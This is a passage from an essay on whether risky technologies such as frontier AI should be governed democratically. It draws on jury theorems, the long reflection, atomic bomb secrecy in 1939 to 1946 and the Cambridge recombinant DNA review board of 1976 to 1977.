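2. An inclusive group thinks in more ways than a small group of experts.
3. Therefore an inclusive group will tend to judge better.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends a version of this argument in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She draws on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a random group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the best individual ones. The best individuals often approach a problem in the same way and get stuck at the same point, while someone in a more varied group can find a way past it. Landemore concludes that including more people is usually an easy way to get this variety, and that they should deliberate and then decide by majority vote.

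The classic result on majority voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a question has one right answer, and voters decide independently, each with a better than even chance of finding it, then the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time.

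All three conditions could fail for AI. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote in a group of the same size is right just 2 per cent of the time, and a larger electorate makes the result worse. Voters' errors may also be correlated, for example because they watched the same misleading video, and then adding more voters helps very little. In the earlier example, when half the variance in the judges' errors is shared, majority rule approves the harmful technology about 8 per cent of the time however many judges take part. Finally, the question "Should we accept this risk for these benefits?" may have no single right answer.

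Hong and Page's result also holds only if the problem-solvers are reasonably capable and can recognize a better solution when somebody offers one. The second condition is especially hard to meet when experts disagree about whether a safety technique works.

Critics of democracy question voters' competence. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that most voters know little about politics and reason about it badly, partly because a single vote almost never changes the result, so careful study is a waste of their time. Few voters could assess a technical argument about whether an AI system is hiding its goals.

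The objection is much stronger against a referendum than against a citizens' assembly. Each member of a 100-person assembly has a real influence on the outcome, and has several weekends and a staff of experts to help them understand the subject. Specialists can also take on part of the task. DemNext's summary describes a division of labour in which experts say what is possible and public deliberation settles what is desirable.

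Even so, the assembly needs someone to tell it the facts. A handful of private firms hold much of the expertise on frontier AI, and they have an interest in the result. If every briefing comes from them, the members will share the firms' mistakes, and correlated mistakes make a majority unreliable. Independent researchers with access to the systems may therefore improve the decision more than adding members would.

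### Uncertainty about values

1. People disagree deeply about what a good future would be, and earlier generations were confident of values that most people now reject.
2. Powerful AI could allow one group to fix its values in place for a very long time.
3. Therefore humanity should reflect together before it takes steps that would settle its future.

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call such a period the long reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes a sequence in which humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then takes time to work out what kind of future is best, and only afterwards commits to one. MacAskill discusses the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about "value lock-in", in which a single set of values becomes dominant and lasts indefinitely. If this had happened a few centuries ago, those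 values might have included acceptance of slavery.

This argument would hold even if the chance of extinction were low, as long as an AI system that did exactly what its owners wanted could make their rule permanent. It also gives a reason to include people with unusual views, because one of them may be right about something nearly everyone else has missed.

A literal long reflection would require someone to stop every government and company from racing ahead while the others think, and an authority powerful enough to do that could impose its own values. MacAskill recognizes a related paradox, that people may have to lock in certain institutions first to keep the future open. Reflection might also make opinion more uniform without making it wiser, since a world assembly in 1700, for example, could well have voted to keep slavery.

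A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. People can agree to avoid choices that would prevent their descendants from changing course, even if they disagree about the ideal future. This principle would rule out, for instance, giving an AI system permanent control of an army, but it would allow most medical and commercial uses of AI. It supports fair elections and limits on concentrated power at least as strongly as it supports a pause in AI development.

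### Himmelreich's case against more participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich accepts that AI needs democratic governance, but opposes the common proposal that many more people take part in many more decisions about it. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that this kind of participation meets no real need for legitimacy and duplicates the work of existing institutions. It also takes time and money, and this burden can itself be unjust. He adds that participants may overlook important moral problems, and that participation is a poor remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

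Much of this is convincing for everyday uses of AI. A hospital that wants software to schedule its operating theatres does not need a citizens' assembly. If it held one, retired people and those with flexible jobs would find it easiest to attend. Health regulators and courts already have authority over the hospital, and legislators can change the rules those bodies apply.

The objections are weaker when a system might endanger everyone. Such decisions are rare, so the burden of holding an assembly would be small compared with what is at stake. Legitimacy also matters more, because people can avoid a badly run hospital more easily than a global catastrophe. Duplication is a problem only if some institution already has the power to refuse deployment. Himmelreich's worry about moral blind spots still applies, especially if all the participants come from the country that expects to profit.

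He would prefer to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic. This may well be the better course for rules about how models behave and for many decisions about deployment. But an agency can stop the development of a dangerous system only if a legislature has given it that power, and even then its orders do not apply to developers in other countries.

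## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1946

Some physicists saw years before 1945 that an atomic bomb might be possible, and a few tried to control what others learned about it. The United States built atomic bombs in secret and dropped them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The atomic bomb was not a black ball, because only a large state could make one.

### Szilard's publication ban

Leo Szilard, the physicist in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, really did try to keep nuclear physics secret. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart reconstructs the attempt from letters, telegrams and interviews. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he then had in mind. They also thought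 secrecy was alien to science. Szilard had expected a cool response, and predicted that precautions would seem premature to many people until it was too late to take them.

News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

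By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction would need. Szilard and another refugee physicist, Edward Teller, wanted to hold the results back. Fermi, the only other person at the meeting, disliked the idea but said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would abide by the majority's wish.

Within weeks Szilard and his friends had arranged a much wider agreement. Prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future results. Niels Bohr cooperated, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

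In Paris, Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold his results. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding if others published first. The team believed that two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan for secrecy, and found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to it. An American news release had also misled them into thinking the main result was already out. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

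One refusal had defeated an agreement among almost everyone else, much as in the unilateralist's curse. But Joliot's team was not reckless, since they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart judges that they were right about the kind of bomb physicists were then imagining.

A similar scheme succeeded a year later. The American government would not impose censorship, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who sat on a National Academy of Sciences committee, used that position to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group controlled all American publication on the subject. It helped that Breit had the standing Szilard lacked, and that papers could easily be stopped at the journals. The war also made scientists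 more willing to agree. France was collapsing as Breit wrote his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

### What Congress knew

Roosevelt kept policy on the bomb within a very small circle. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account the government released days after Hiroshima, describes a December 1941 meeting of this "Top Policy Group" attended by Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the science administrator Vannevar Bush. The group's other members were General George Marshall and James Conant, the president of Harvard.

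The project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Congress paid for it without debate because the War Department hid the money in larger Army budgets. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, asked about one of the plants and dropped the matter at Stimson's request. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who helped get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for.

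The secrecy also involved deception. At one meeting recorded in the Military Policy Committee's *Minutes of Meetings*, the project's supervisors heard a cover story about the Los Alamos laboratory that they would let leak to make local people less curious.

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and received his first full briefing about the bomb on 25 April. In a memorandum for that meeting, Stimson (1945) warned of a possible "disaster to civilization" and said that a select committee would advise the executive and the legislature once secrecy eased. Congress could not debate the bomb until after the Army had used it.

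### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to start a fusion reaction that spread around the planet. This would have been a Type-0 disaster, meaning an accidental one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, travelled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that ignition was extremely unlikely.

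Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They calculated that heated air would always radiate energy away faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was unsatisfactory. Their report is dated a year after the first test, but physicists had done the essential calculations before the test.

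Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later rejected this account and said that ignition had never been a real possibility. If Compton did use such a threshold, it was a large risk to accept on other people's behalf, since a three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion or so people then alive amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting later generations. Many people might have accepted that risk to defeat Hitler, but a few scientists decided for them.

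More independent physicists might have improved the physics, but a vote would not have. A calculation cannot easily establish a risk as low as three in a million, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation may be larger than that. Secrecy limited the number of people who could look for mistakes. Just before the test on 16 July 1945, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. When Conant saw the flash, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

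### The Interim Committee

In early May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, formed an Interim Committee to advise on how to use the bomb and what to do about atomic energy after the war. According to the US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb*, the members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, officials from the Navy and State departments, and James Byrnes, who soon became Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised them as a Scientific Panel. Almost all the members were civilians, as the Nuclear Museum points out, but none held elected office.

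On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be an important war plant surrounded by workers' houses. It also discussed the problem of "undesirable scientists" at that meeting, according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents. On 1 June the members met executives from four companies that were helping to build the bomb, and then recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. They reaffirmed the recommendation on 21 June. Ralph Bard, the Navy's representative, dissented on 27 June and asked for a preliminary warning.

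Britain was the one foreign government with a formal say in the use of the bomb. Under a wartime agreement, neither Britain nor the United States could use it on a third country without the other's consent. At the Combined Policy Committee (1945) meeting on 4 July, Field Marshal Wilson reported that Britain agreed to its use against Japan. The Interim Committee had already recommended abolishing the consent requirement.

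Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between diplomacy and force. Barton Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris describes Truman's role as a decision not to override existing plans. If Bernstein or Norris is right, the important choices came earlier, when even fewer people knew enough to object.

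### The scientists' report, poll and petition

After Arthur Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June, seven of them formed a committee under the Nobel laureate James Franck. In *The Franck Report*, dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. They also argued that having more bombs would not make the country safe, because a rival who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first.

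They therefore wanted to reveal the bomb with a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. But if international control seemed unlikely, Franck and colleagues thought it might be better to postpone even a demonstration, because this would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

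The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee had made its recommendation. The Scientific Panel (1945) advised on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", although it also wanted to tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used. Stimson may never have read the Franck Report, but an aide summarized its arguments for him on 26 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, later remembered feeling that a "soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

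In July, Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, polled its scientists at Compton's suggestion. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
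| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite this result. The first three options, which all allowed full use eventually, together won 87 per cent, but 85 per cent rejected immediate full use, the option closest to the official plan. How to interpret the vote depends largely on what the 69 people who chose the second option understood by a "military demonstration in Japan", which could mean bombing either a city or an empty site. The poll took one afternoon and was not a deliberation, since each person read the options and put a number in an envelope.

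Szilard meanwhile organized a petition. His first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman to rule out atomic attacks in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. He softened it to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, the petition asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. The archival copy has 70 names, including Szilard's.

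Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It passed from Compton to the Army officers running the project and ended up in a file marked secret, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Officials later made lists classifying the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important", often noting when their employment had ended. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

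The secrecy that hid the bomb from the public also limited what its scientists knew about the war. They had no access to the intercepted Japanese diplomatic cables that senior officials were reading. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the Scientific Panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

### After Hiroshima

Once the bomb was public knowledge, the scientists could campaign openly. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy and imposed severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. The House committee at first held only one day of hearings. Scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington, lobbied legislators and founded what became the Federation of American Scientists.

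In 1945 the Senate set up its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy under Brien McMahon. The committee questioned General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the project, in public on 28 November. Its scientific adviser, Edward Condon, had resigned from Los Alamos in 1943 after objecting to the laboratory's security rules.

Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control to five civilian commissioners and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. This was a considerable victory for the scientists. But the Act, though openly debated, also made information about atomic weapons secret by default, whoever produced it, which would make later debates harder.

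Efforts to put atomic energy under international control failed. Byrnes had opposed raising the matter early. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) records him saying in October 1945 that he had begged Stimson not to recommend that Truman discuss international consultation. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous atomic activities, including uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after these controls were working.

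The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, which would have required the Americans to disarm before they could verify that nobody was cheating. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept foreign inspectors while its rival was still armed. Ten members of the UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

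Franck and colleagues had predicted that a surprise attack would make such an agreement harder to reach. The outcome fits their prediction but does not confirm it, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused inspection anyway. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

### Was the secrecy justified?

The best argument for secrecy comes from 1940. Fermi and a colleague had measured a property of carbon that made it suitable for a nuclear reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. German scientists later measured the same property wrongly and gave up on carbon for a scarce alternative, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A public debate about the American project could also have encouraged Germany to put more effort into its own.

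Fear of a German bomb was also the main reason many scientists joined. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found strong evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, but work continued at full speed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the original reason for the work no longer applied, but hardly anyone else left. In April 1945 Groves told Truman that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", which suggests that the project's leaders had a broader purpose than many of its scientists.

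The war with Japan still gave officials a reason to withhold technical details and military plans, but it does not explain why Congress had no part in the decision. Seven legislators had known about the project since 1944 and kept it secret, and Stimson could have asked some of them to join the Interim Committee. Meanwhile, Soviet spies inside the project were sending Moscow information that most of Congress did not have.

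A secret committee that included a few legislators would still have been far from democratic deliberation, and it might well have made the same recommendation. But secrecy also limited the options. A public warning, a demonstration or talks with the Soviet Union would each have required the government to reveal the bomb before using it, so as long as officials treated surprise as essential, they ruled out most of what the Chicago scientists asked them to consider.

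## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 to 1977

In 1939 Szilard had asked physicists to keep dangerous results to themselves. In July 1974 a committee of American biologists instead held a press conference, where they said that a new technique, recombinant DNA, might be hazardous and asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it. Two years later the dispute over the technique reached the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the council asked a board of residents for advice.

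Recombinant DNA technology joins genetic material from different organisms. An enzyme cuts DNA at particular points, and pieces cut by the same enzyme stick together. Researchers can then put the combined DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. They usually chose *E. coli* because they knew it well, but it also lives in the human gut. People feared that an altered bacterium would escape from a laboratory and spread a new disease, which in Bostrom's terms would be a Type-0 disaster.

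### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the worry about recombinant DNA to one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. Within two years a newly discovered enzyme had made DNA much easier to join. Biologists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

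His committee asked for a pause on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to draw up rules. Scientists stopped the experiments voluntarily. It probably helped that the pause covered little of their work and that an international meeting was due to review it early the next year.

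That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists attended, 90 of them American, and Berg chose the final list of participants. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists came on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organizers left biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter to the meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate the technique wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

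Some relevant expertise was also scarce. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked the members of one drafting panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little.

On the last morning, an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the final statement. One was James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had helped call for the pause but now wanted it to end without such detailed restrictions.

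The rules that followed matched each experiment to a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, the least strict, to P4, which required airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. On 23 June 1976, NIH issued full guidelines, which applied only to research with government funding.

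People still cite Asilomar as a model of responsible self-regulation. The biologists interrupted promising work before anyone was known to have been hurt, and agreed on precautions that required extra time and money. But scholars have long criticized the conference as insular, as Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*. The guest list supports this criticism, and so does Fredrickson's account, although he was the NIH director who issued the guidelines. He writes that the lawyers' warnings about liability and government control made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves.

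Both readings can be correct, since people can take a danger seriously and still exclude others from the decision. But the biologists warned of the danger publicly, which made the later debate in Cambridge possible.

### Harvard's laboratory and the council's moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory at P3, the second-strictest containment level. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), the university placed a notice of a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages in February 1976. The notice mentioned renovating space for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids", but not recombinant DNA, and few people came to the meeting.

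Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, and some scientists who shared their worries invited city councillor Barbara Ackermann to an internal review. The review committee approved the experiments on 4 June. Its chairman, Francis Pipkin, told *The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, "There is no evidence from which to decide", though he saw no reason to think the work especially dangerous. Four days later the *Boston Phoenix* ran the story on its cover, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings.

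Vellucci had fought Harvard for years and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. At the first hearing, on 23 June, he told the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were not scientists, according to MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). Biologists testified on both sides. Science for the People complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers, including the opponents.

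After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Experiments at lower containment levels continued, according to Science for the People's article from that year, although some later accounts describe a ban on all recombinant DNA work. The group thought it was a mistake to let them continue, because the levels were supposed to reflect differences in risk that nobody had measured.

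The council later extended the moratorium for another three months. The delay had little effect on Harvard, since its laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977, but MIT already had P3 laboratories it could have used.

Massachusetts law gave cities broad powers to remove threats to public health. Scheffler argues that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to treat recombinant DNA as such a threat. A city council had no say over national research policy, but it could act against a danger to people living near a laboratory.

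### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the council on 6 August, Sullivan (1976) explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a side. He chose residents "from different walks of life" instead.

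Accounts disagree about how many members the board had. Sullivan's letter lists nine, starting with Francis Comunale, the city's health commissioner, who was to chair the board and also receive its advice. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, report that Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight members to decide. They also say that the board had equal numbers of men and women, which is true only without Comunale.

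| Voting member | Occupation or public role |
|---|---|
| Daniel Hayes, who became chairman | Businessman, former mayor and councillor |
| Mary Lucille Banach | Nun, secretary to a hospital's board of directors |
| John Brusch | Physician specializing in infectious diseases |
| Constance Hughes | Public health nurse and social worker |
| Sheldon Krimsky | Associate director of a policy programme at Tufts University |
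| William LeMessurier | Structural engineer |
| Mary Nicoloro | Member of a neighbourhood committee, director of a family charity |
| Cornelia Wheeler | Former councillor who had chaired a health and hospitals committee |

One official picked the board's eight members and did not try to make them represent the population, so it was not a citizens' assembly in the sense used earlier. Two of the members had held city office and two worked in medicine. Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, admired the board but warned that the method depends on who chooses the members.

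The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, inspect laboratory plans and ask for reports from the universities' safety committees. Sullivan gave it two months, but it met twice a week for more than four. The Harvard Crimson's retrospective *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

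The members heard from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, critics and laboratory technicians. They cross-examined experts from both sides, in some ways like a jury, and everyone on the board helped list the open questions. They wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Vellucci wanted a "100 per cent guarantee", which no scientist could give.

Krimsky later wrote that the members noticed how little data supported claims that the research was free of risk. Scientists had argued from analogy and evolutionary theory, or had extrapolated from a few tests. Some members also doubted that tests under ideal conditions would predict what happened in a working laboratory. Krimsky was describing his own board, so his praise for its thoroughness needs outside support. Dalton's report *DNA, Eventually* offers some, since the biologists George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who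 disagreed about the research, both told the student newspaper that the board had impressed them.

### From recommendations to law

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with further conditions, the most important being that every P3 experiment use bacteria of at least EK-2 grade, which are weakened so that they rarely survive outside the laboratory. The board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. Meselson thought this protection would be enough even for P4 experiments, and he did not believe any of the other 12 NIH-funded sites required it. Hayes replied that some experiments might later move down from P4 to P3, and that the extra precaution would cause researchers little trouble.

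The board also wanted laboratories to check whether altered organisms were escaping, and it wanted health studies of the local population. A city committee would oversee all the research. The universities' safety committees would include laboratory technicians, and workers would receive safety training.

The board also asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to private industry and to keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA. The guidelines dealt mainly with short-term risks. If an organism caused an illness that took decades to appear, doctors would need such a register to trace it.

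The council did not accept the report at once. It extended the moratorium by 30 days, though Vellucci had asked for 90. On 7 February he proposed banning the research completely. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when this failed, all nine councillors, including Vellucci, voted for an ordinance based on the review board's recommendations. Vellucci filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance prohibited experiments that needed more than P3 and EK-2 containment, and created a five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the rest. It made most of the board's advice binding on universities in Cambridge.

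### What happened afterwards

The feared epidemic did not happen. Cambridge Day, a local news site, reported in 2026 that there had been no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. An accident in June 1982 did cause concern in the city. A technician at the biotechnology company Biogen poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president later sampled water from nearby sewers.

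P3 research at MIT was delayed by about seven months. Harvard got its laboratory, and the city committee inspected it in October 1978. In 1981 the council passed further rules, aimed mainly at private companies, that made them share the cost of enforcement. Biogen still came to Cambridge, and Vellucci attended the opening. He said he had "no fear of recombinant DNA as long as it paid taxes", a remark repeated in *From Controversy to Cure*. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge.

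Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance helped to anchor the biotechnology industry in the city. Scheffler argues that firms and their lenders could plan a building once they knew the rules, whereas a town without rules might start its own angry debate after construction had begun. This is plausible, and the industry's growth at least shows that strict local rules did not drive companies away. It does not show that the rules caused the boom, because Harvard, MIT and the local hospitals would have attracted biotechnology companies in any case.

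### How much credit the board deserves

The board allowed research that turned out to be safe, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, since a careless board would have allowed it too. The best evidence about the main hazard came later, from scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth. They concluded that there was no serious danger of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turning into an epidemic germ. NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978. The scientists would probably have reached their conclusion, and NIH would probably have relaxed its rules, without the Cambridge board. The additional precautions probably prevented no disease, because laboratories elsewhere followed only the federal rules and caused no known epidemic.

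Some of the board's conclusions did not depend on the later evidence. Scientists' assurances in 1976 went beyond their data, as Pipkin had more or less admitted. The board also saw that rules for government-funded research would not cover private companies, and according to Scheffler, commercial work soon made up at least 95 per cent of the technique's use. The city allowed the research under conditions it could revise, which avoided both a needless ban and a decision based on trust alone.

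The Cambridge debate's main omission was deliberate misuse. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, later said that the debate had been almost entirely about accidental release and had ignored bioterrorism. The board's instructions mentioned only public health within the city, and the board wrote in its report that wider philosophical questions were beyond its task. It did insist that decisions about hazardous research should not be left to the "inner circles of the scientific establishment". Still, a board with the same instructions could approve a laboratory as leak-proof without asking whether the laboratory's published results would help somebody make a weapon.

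### The scientists' objections

Many scientists opposed local control. Sidney Udenfriend, a member of the NIH advisory committee, feared that if outsiders could question this research, they would go on to question much else. His argument defended scientists' independence and had no bearing on whether the experiments were safe. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that bureaucracy could make a career in research intolerable. Poorly designed rules could do that, but Robert Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that those rules were fairly easy to follow.

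The scientists had better reason to worry about politics. Vellucci gained politically from confronting Harvard, however risky the research was, and the first vote passed by a majority of one. Sullivan's board reduced this problem because its members had months to study the evidence and did not have to run for election.

Neer notes that when scientists agreed to stop work, many residents took it as an admission that the work was dangerous. By 1977 most of the molecular biologists at one conference were saying publicly that their own early warnings had been exaggerated. If voicing honest doubts leads to years of hearings, the next group of researchers may keep theirs private.

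### Research could have moved

Ackermann, who guided the ordinance through the council, argued that a ban would be useless because scientists would carry on in "basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. She was exaggerating, because a P3 laboratory needs controlled access and negative air pressure, and Harvard's cost $600,000. But a biologist could have moved to another university, and NIH already paid for such work at a dozen other places.

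How much this matters depends on the hazard. A ban in Cambridge could have protected its residents if the danger was to technicians and people living beside the laboratory, though it might only have moved the risk to people in another town. It would have protected almost nobody from a worldwide epidemic. Daniel Branton, the head of Harvard's biohazards committee, had asked why anyone should talk only about Cambridge when people came to Harvard from everywhere. He meant to play down local fears, but his remark is a good argument for making the decision at a higher level.

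The council's rules gave scientists much less reason to leave than a ban would have. Other places also copied them, leaving fewer without rules. Eight more cities and two states later passed laws on DNA research, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

National rules could have solved the problem of movement while removing the city's power. In March 1977 a federal committee recommended that national regulations override state and local ones. Park and Thacher report that many scientists and drug companies saw this preemption as the main attraction of a federal law. A rival bill from Senator Edward Kennedy would have let communities be stricter. Congress passed neither, and Cambridge kept its ordinance. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) provides that if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last version stays in force within the city.

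### Frontier AI and the Cambridge conditions

Several conditions that made the Cambridge board useful also apply to frontier AI. Experts disagree about the danger, and many of them benefit if the work continues. Residents could question these experts for months, as the board did, and some organizers of citizens' panels on AI have tried shorter versions of this process. AI developers also need data centres, which usually require local permission.

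But a city that refuses a data centre does not keep the model away from its residents, because people anywhere can still use it, including against those residents. The universities depended on a public funder that could withdraw their grants, while private investors pay for most frontier AI. The Cambridge board could also call on eminent biologists who had no stake in Harvard's laboratory and understood the experiments as well as Harvard's scientists did, whereas outside experts on a frontier model often know only what its developer lets them see.

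The biologists also had an agreed scale of containment. The standard strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same while they studied it, so evidence from 1977 was still useful in 1978. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, and a board that had approved one model on good evidence would still have to examine the next one.

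## Mirror bacteria, 2024 to 2026

Biologists were already using recombinant DNA when the Cambridge board met, but mirror bacteria do not exist. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had once hoped to make mirror bacteria, asked that no one create them. They argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, that the risks were unprecedented and the benefits small (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024).

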